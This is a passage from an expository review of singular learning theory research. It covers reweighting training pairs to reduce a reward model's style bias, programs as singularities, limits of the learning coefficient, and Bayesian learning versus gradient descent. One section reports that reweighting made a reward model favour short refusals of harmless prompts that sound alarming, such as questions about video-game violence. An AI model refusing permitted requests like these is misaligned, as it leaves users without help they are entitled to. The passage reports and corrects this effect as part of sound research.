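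The observables were the losses on three parts of the benchmark, where style helps, where the styles match and where style misleads. The target was to raise the loss by 2 units in the first part and lower it by 1 in the second and 2 in the third. The pseudo-inverse gave a weight for every training pair. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, the researchers swapped the better and worse responses. They also tried a more detailed target, splitting each part by topic to get 15 observables. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

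| Training weights | Style helps | Styles match | Style misleads | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| from 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| from 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy rose by 14.2 points where style misleads and fell by 14.0 where it helps, while overall accuracy fell by 0.4. The model became much less dependent on style but no better at judging content. This result matches the target, which explicitly included doing worse where style helps.

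The gain is similar to SteerRM's best result, 13.2 points on a different model. SteerRM suppresses formatting features from a sparse autoencoder while a reward model runs, and it needs neither retraining nor compute-heavy sampling. Some of the sampling may be avoidable, because the weights also worked on other models. Without any new measurements, they raised accuracy on examples where style misleads by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 in the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the weights capture something about the training pairs that isn't specific to one network's internal structure.

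Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that used only the difference in length between the two responses. In a single run, it raised accuracy by 30.0 points where style misleads, but lowered it by 41.3 points where style helps and by 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. Patterning did less damage, but the comparison was not very fair because, for pairs with a typical difference in length, the simpler rule changed the weights by about 2.5, while the patterning weights had a standard deviation of only 0.56. A rule that changed the weights less might have done better.

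The researchers could trace one side effect to specific training pairs because each pair has its own weight. Some prompts in the benchmark sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. With three observables, accuracy on these prompts fell by 44.1 points where style helps. In those cases the correct response is usually a long answer and the incorrect one a short refusal. The researchers found 2,112 similar training pairs, with an average weight of only 0.27. Resetting these weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall to 13.3 points and kept all of the gain where style misleads. The target with 15 observables also avoided most of the fall, but did worse on RewardBench 2.

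The researchers consulted both benchmarks when choosing the targets and the strength of the intervention, so neither was a fully independent test. They also acknowledge that the changes were far too large for the linear approximation to be reliable. The direction still worked in the experiments, but this does not follow from the theory.

The experiment also provides little evidence about degeneracy or internal structure. The observables were losses on labelled examples, not measurements of heads or other components. Susceptibilities of this kind resemble classical influence functions. The sampler's curvature threshold $\gamma/a$ was about 167, and in directions with curvature far below that, the susceptibilities nearly reduce to a simple comparison of gradients. An ordinary influence method, or sampling with uniform noise, might therefore have produced similar weights, but Wang and colleagues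 didn't compare their weights with those from either method.

### Control and discovery

All three experiments changed the trained networks in roughly the intended direction, which is good evidence that these measurements can help control training. The experiments are much weaker evidence that the measurements can reveal unknown structure, because the pseudo-inverse needs a target and the researchers already knew what they wanted to change. In the induction experiment, they had already identified the circuit. In the bracket experiment, they knew both rules and had a test that showed which one a network used. For the reward model, a benchmark had already defined the bias.

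Resolution, the non-profit where Wang, Donoway and Murfet work, makes a similar distinction in its launch post, suggesting that singular learning theory may provide the knobs for influencing a model but not the settings. Finding the knobs also currently depends partly on human judgement. Wang and Murfet reweighted along the second component because they recognised it.

Their experiments with the "fin" of spacing tokens come closer to discovery, because nobody knew about this structure until it appeared in a plot of susceptibilities. They stunted the fin by replacing runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces, and grew a similar one by replacing half of the closing curly brackets with runs of 1 to 50 brackets. But they designed both changes after looking at the plot, without using the pseudo-inverse.

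A better test of discovery would start with a component of the response matrix that nobody has interpreted. Researchers could reweight the data along it, predict from the matrix which heads should change most, and retrain the network before trying to interpret the component. If those heads changed and others didn't, the component would probably correspond to a real part of the network's computation, though researchers would still have to work out what that part does.

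## Does the theory allow an algorithm to be read from local geometry?

The best theoretical argument that geometry can reveal an algorithm comes from ordinary programs, whose algorithms are known exactly. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) places programs in a continuous space, defines a loss on it, and proves how a program's structure affects the shape of the loss near that program.

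### Programs as points in a landscape

The programs are Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Each has a table of rules that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for every combination of current symbol and internal state. A second machine, the simulator, runs the program by looking up its rules.

Murfet and Troiani replace each entry in the table with a probability distribution over possible values, and the simulator draws a new sample each time it reads the entry. An ordinary program is the special case in which every entry is certain. Near such a program, the coordinates $w_1,\dots,w_d$ are the probabilities of particular misreadings, such as "stay" in place of "move right".

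For a program that answers yes or no, the probability of a wrong answer on input $x$ is approximately $\sum_i g_i(x)w_i$, where $g_i(x)$ counts the places in the computation at which a single misreading of type $i$ would spoil the answer. Near the program, the excess loss lies between two fixed multiples of the average square of this probability, which is

$$H(w)\approx\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}_x[g_i(x)g_j(x)]\,w_iw_j$$

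The Hessian of $H$ therefore has entries $2\,\mathbb{E}_x[g_i(x)g_j(x)]$, which are large when two misreadings spoil the same answers. Murfet and Troiani prove a similar formula for every higher derivative, using counts of combinations of misreadings.

The main example is a program that accepts any string of As and Bs containing at least one A. It starts in a "reject" state, moves right past any Bs, and switches to "accept" when it reaches an A. It has six rules and 30 possible misreadings. When the program runs for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, each of 24 misreadings never changes the answer when it occurs alone. The table gives $g_i(x)$ for the other six.

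| Rule and misreading | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, in reject: accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, in reject: fails to accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, in accept: switches to reject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, in reject: accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, in reject: stays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, in reject: moves left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

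The third misreading matters only for strings that begin with A and the others only for strings that begin with B, so the Hessian entries linking the third to the others are zero. More generally, if a program handles two kinds of input with separate rules, the Hessian has a block of zeros between those rules.

But the geometry also merges errors that a programmer would distinguish. Failing to accept an A, staying after a B and moving left after a B all affect only the string BA. Their rows are multiples of one another, so together they add only one direction in which the loss curves. In total, it curves in only four of the 30 directions. The Hessian shows that these three errors have the same effect, but it doesn't show that one concerns the program's decision and the other two concern its movement.

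The landscape is flatter around programs that tolerate errors. If a program gives the right answer despite up to $C$ misreadings, drawn from $d$ permitted kinds, the first nonzero terms in $H$ have degree at least $2(C+1)$, and the LLC is at most $d/(2(C+1))$. The example program tolerates any one of its 24 harmless misreadings, so its LLC is at most 6 when only those can occur, half the maximum of 12 for a 24-dimensional space. The bound doesn't extend to all 30 misreadings, because no later step can correct an error in the last step.

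### What carries over to neural networks

These results are proved for yes-or-no programs on one particular simulator, with a fixed number of steps and finitely many inputs. They describe how a program's structure affects the geometry, and only some features of the geometry allow the reverse inference. For instance, a Hessian entry of zero shows that no input is sensitive to both misreadings, because the counts $g_i(x)$ can't be negative.

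In a neural network, the corresponding quantities are gradients, which can be negative and therefore cancel. Suppose two inputs are equally common. Increasing one weight raises the output equally on both, while increasing another raises it on the first and lowers it by the same amount on the second. With squared error, the Hessian entry linking the two weights is zero, although both weights affect the output on both inputs.

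Different programs can also have the same LLC. Murfet and Troiani examine a second program for the same task, which erases letters as it reads them and moves left after accepting. For the misreading in which the program fails to accept an A, both programs have the same counts and an LLC of ½.

The geometry also depends on how the simulator runs the program. A simulator could recognise part of a program and look up the result instead of carrying out the steps, which would hide that part's structure. Murfet and Troiani add that most ways of making programs continuous would reveal little beyond unused code. They chose theirs so that a small movement in the space of programs corresponds to a meaningful error in the computation. Their theorems don't show that small changes to a neural network's weights also correspond to meaningful errors.

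Structural Bayesianism, the idea that the geometry reflects the algorithm, remains a hypothesis for neural networks. *Structural Inference* borrows a definition from physics, in which internal structure is whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses. Susceptibilities automatically reveal structure under that definition, but this doesn't establish that the structure is an algorithm in the usual sense.

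### Different circuits with the same learning coefficient

Small examples show how much a single number can leave out. Let a model's output be $f=a+b-ab$, with trained weights $a=b=1$. For weights of 0 or 1 this is the logical OR, so either weight alone can give an output of 1. If $a=1+x$ and $b=1+y$, the output is $1-xy$, which changes only if both weights change. The table compares this model with $f=ab$, the logical AND, at the same weights. For both models, the loss is the squared difference between the output and 1.

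| | OR: $a+b-ab$ | AND: $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with one weight set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both weights set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLC of each weight separately | 0 | ½ |
| LLC of both weights together | ½ | ½ |
| Rank of the Hessian | 0 | 1 |

The joint LLC is the same for both models, even though the OR model works with either weight and the other model needs both. The separate LLCs differ between the models, but on their own they make both weights in the OR model look unused. Removing one weight at a time gives the same false impression.

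Comparing the joint LLC with the separate LLCs would reveal the backup only if the researcher measured the right weights together. Pythia-1B's 144 components form 10,296 pairs, and its redundancy in layer 0 involved eight heads.

The LLC also doesn't measure how strongly a weight affects the output. Suppose the output is $sw$, where $s$ is a fixed number and the trained weight is $w=1$. If $w$ changes by $x$, the squared error is $s^2x^2$, so the LLC is ½ for every nonzero $s$. Yet setting the weight to zero changes the output by 0.1 if $s=0.1$ and by 10 if $s=10$.

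The practical estimate does distinguish these cases. With $a=30$ and $\gamma=300$ in the sampler, it is about 0.001 for $s=0.1$ and 0.48 for $s=10$. So the estimate can be more informative than the exact LLC about a component's importance, but only because it deviates from the theoretical quantity.

### What the full set of posterior averages determines

The LLC is one of many quantities that researchers can calculate from the localized posterior. Another is the average of $xy$, which is zero by symmetry in the OR model but negative in the AND model, because there an increase in one weight has to offset a decrease in the other. This average distinguishes the two models and the joint LLC does not, but researchers first have to think of measuring it.

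Elliott and Murfet note that averages over a rich enough class of observables determine the whole distribution. Anyone who knew the density $p(w)$ of the localized posterior could recover the loss, up to a constant:

$$L(w)=-\frac1a\left(\log p(w)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)+\text{constant}$$

Similarly, knowing how every observable responds to a single token would determine, up to a constant, the difference between that token's loss and the overall loss as a function of the weights.

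In principle, the full set of averages contains far more information than the LLC. But researchers already have the trained weights and can calculate these losses directly, so the averages are useful only if a manageable number of them makes the algorithm easier to understand.

Elliott and Murfet illustrate the idea with the Ising model, a grid of magnets called spins that point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. They divided a 20 × 20 grid into three regions, with a wall between two of them and the third open to both. They measured the covariance of six individual spins with the total spin of each region. Each spin had a covariance of about 25 to 41 with its own region, while spins in the two separated regions had covariances of 0 to 1 with the region across the wall. One can therefore infer the wall from the covariances without inspecting the grid.

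However, Elliott and Murfet defined the three regions themselves, and two of the three boundaries between them had no wall. The result also depends on the temperature. In a simpler grid with two halves joined by a small gap, a spin's covariance with its own half was at one point more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. Near the critical temperature, where distant spins become correlated, the ratio fell towards 1. A sampler for a neural network might likewise need the right settings to separate two circuits. Even with a perfect map of which parts interact, we wouldn't know what they compute.

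Some algorithms remain indistinguishable even to someone who knows the loss at every weight setting. Consider two models with weights $p=q=½$ that both output $(p+q)x$:

- The first adds the weights, computes $h=(p+q)x$ and outputs $h$.
- The second computes $h=px$ and $k=qx$ separately and outputs $h+k$.

The two models give the same output for all inputs and weights, so they have identical losses, posteriors and LLCs. Only an internal intervention distinguishes them. Setting the internal value $h$ to zero makes the first model output 0 and the second output $x/2$.

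This is less of a problem for real networks, because researchers know the architecture and therefore which internal values exist. They can also record how a network responds to interventions as its weights change, and Ji and colleagues include interventions in their response map. But researchers then have to choose the interventions, because the loss landscape alone doesn't determine them.

### Can finite data recover these averages?

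*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that measurements on a finite dataset approach the true susceptibilities, even for degenerate models. The result holds as $a=n\beta$ grows without limit and $\beta$ shrinks to zero, so the number of examples $n$ must grow faster than $a$. It also requires the loss to be analytic in the weights, which generally excludes networks with ReLU neurons.

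For a single head, the estimator converges to the true susceptibility divided by an unknown positive constant. The constant is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect how a head's responses compare across tokens. Rescaling each head's responses to have the same variance, as researchers did for the two-layer model, also removes the constant.

However, the proof assumes exact samples from the posterior and doesn't account for the errors of SGLD. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SGLD with a constant step size has a bias that doesn't vanish, and that the bias from having finitely many examples is not well understood. So the theorem supports the definition of the estimator more than any particular measurement. It also concerns only whether the estimator measures the response correctly, not whether the response reveals an algorithm.

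### Approximate singularities

Dmitry Vaintrob, who co-wrote the modular addition study, objects that real networks learn from finite data and that their singularities are only approximate. A direction that looks degenerate may have very slight curvature rather than none.

For example, the loss $c^2w^2+w^4$ has an exact LLC of ¼ if $c=0$ and ½ for any nonzero $c$, however small. With $c=0.01$ and no localization term, perfect sampling would give an estimate of about 0.25 at $a=10{,}000$ and 0.37 at $a=10^8$, and would approach ½ only at much larger $a$. For a standard Bayesian learner, $a$ is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the learner therefore behaves as if the direction were singular, although it is not singular in the limit that defines the LLC.

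This is a serious problem for interpreting the exact LLC, because a tiny change in the loss can alter it without noticeably changing what the network does. It is less serious for the estimates, which describe the landscape at the scale of the samples, where an approximate singularity can still reflect real structure. A single LLC estimate is then not enough, and researchers should report how it changes with $a$.

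Some recent work tries to extend the theory to finite data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite samples. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) proposes response functions as a finite-sample counterpart to quantities like the LLC and reports consistent qualitative behaviour in mixture models, reduced-rank regression and neural networks. Murfet and Troiani expect that terms the LLC leaves out may matter when a Bayesian learner chooses between programs.

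### Does a low learning coefficient explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse has criticised singular learning theory as an account of why neural networks generalise. Watanabe's formula relates a Bayesian learner's error on new data to the LLC, but it doesn't explain why solutions to real problems should have a low LLC.

In Lau and colleagues' one-weight model, for example, the random lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and the copying rule has an LLC of 1/2. If the two agree on 1,000 training examples, a Bayesian learner would favour the lookup table by $1000^{7/16}$, or about 20 to 1 (ignoring constant factors), even if copying were the right rule for every other input.

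The formula also assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so in the bracket experiment both counting and checking the nesting could have a low expected error. The formula doesn't show which would handle the omitted strings correctly.

The work on Turing machines gives a partial answer. Unused code often adds free directions, so among programs given the same amount of space, shorter ones will often have lower LLCs. That would lead a Bayesian learner to prefer short programs. But error tolerance can also lower the LLC, and it may require extra code. How closely a low LLC matches simplicity therefore depends on how the weights encode the algorithm, which nobody has worked out for large networks.

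This criticism weakens the claim that networks generalise because they have low LLCs. It is a much weaker objection to reading an algorithm from geometry, because the geometry around a lookup table could still identify it as a lookup table.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which can behave very differently. Suppose a loss with one weight has two perfect solutions, and at distance $x$ from them it rises like $x^2$ around the first and like $x^4$ around the second. With 10,000 examples, weights within about 0.01 of the first solution and 0.1 of the second fit the data nearly perfectly. A Bayesian learner therefore assigns about 10 times as much probability to the region around the second, and about 100 times as much with $10^8$ examples. Gradient descent without noise moves downhill from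 its starting point, so if the loss has a single peak midway between the solutions, it finds whichever is closer to that point, however many examples there are.

Real training uses small random batches, and the resulting noise may push networks towards flatter regions. This could bring training closer to Bayesian learning, but there is also evidence that the two differ. The learning rate, batch size and momentum all affected the LLC in the image classifiers that Lau and colleagues trained, and none of these appears in the Bayesian posterior. The regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues also did not switch to memorisation in some cases where a Bayesian learner eventually would.

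*Patterning* assumes that gradient descent finds solutions the posterior favours. The bracket experiment is limited evidence for this. No general theorem yet connects gradient descent to Bayesian learning, and in September 2026 Levine described the question as unresolved.

How training reaches a solution matters much less for reading an algorithm from a trained network than for predicting which algorithm a network will learn, or when it will switch from one to another. As Wang and colleagues explain, the full posterior may spread over many separate solutions, while the localized posterior covers only the surroundings of the one that training found. The localized posterior's shape depends on the loss there and on the sampler's settings, not on how the network reached that point.
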